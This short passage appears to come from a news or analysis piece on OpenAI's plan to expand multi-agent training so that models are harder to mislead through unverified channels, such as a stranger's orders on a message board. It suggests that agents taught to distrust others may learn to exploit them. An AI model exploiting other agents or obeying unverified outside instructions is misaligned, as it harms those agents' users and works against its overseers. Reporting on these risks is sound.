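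The result also complicates OpenAI's plan to expand its multi-agent training so that models are harder to mislead through unverified channels. This training should make an agent less likely to follow a stranger's orders on a message board, but an agent that learns to distrust other agents may also learn to exploit them.
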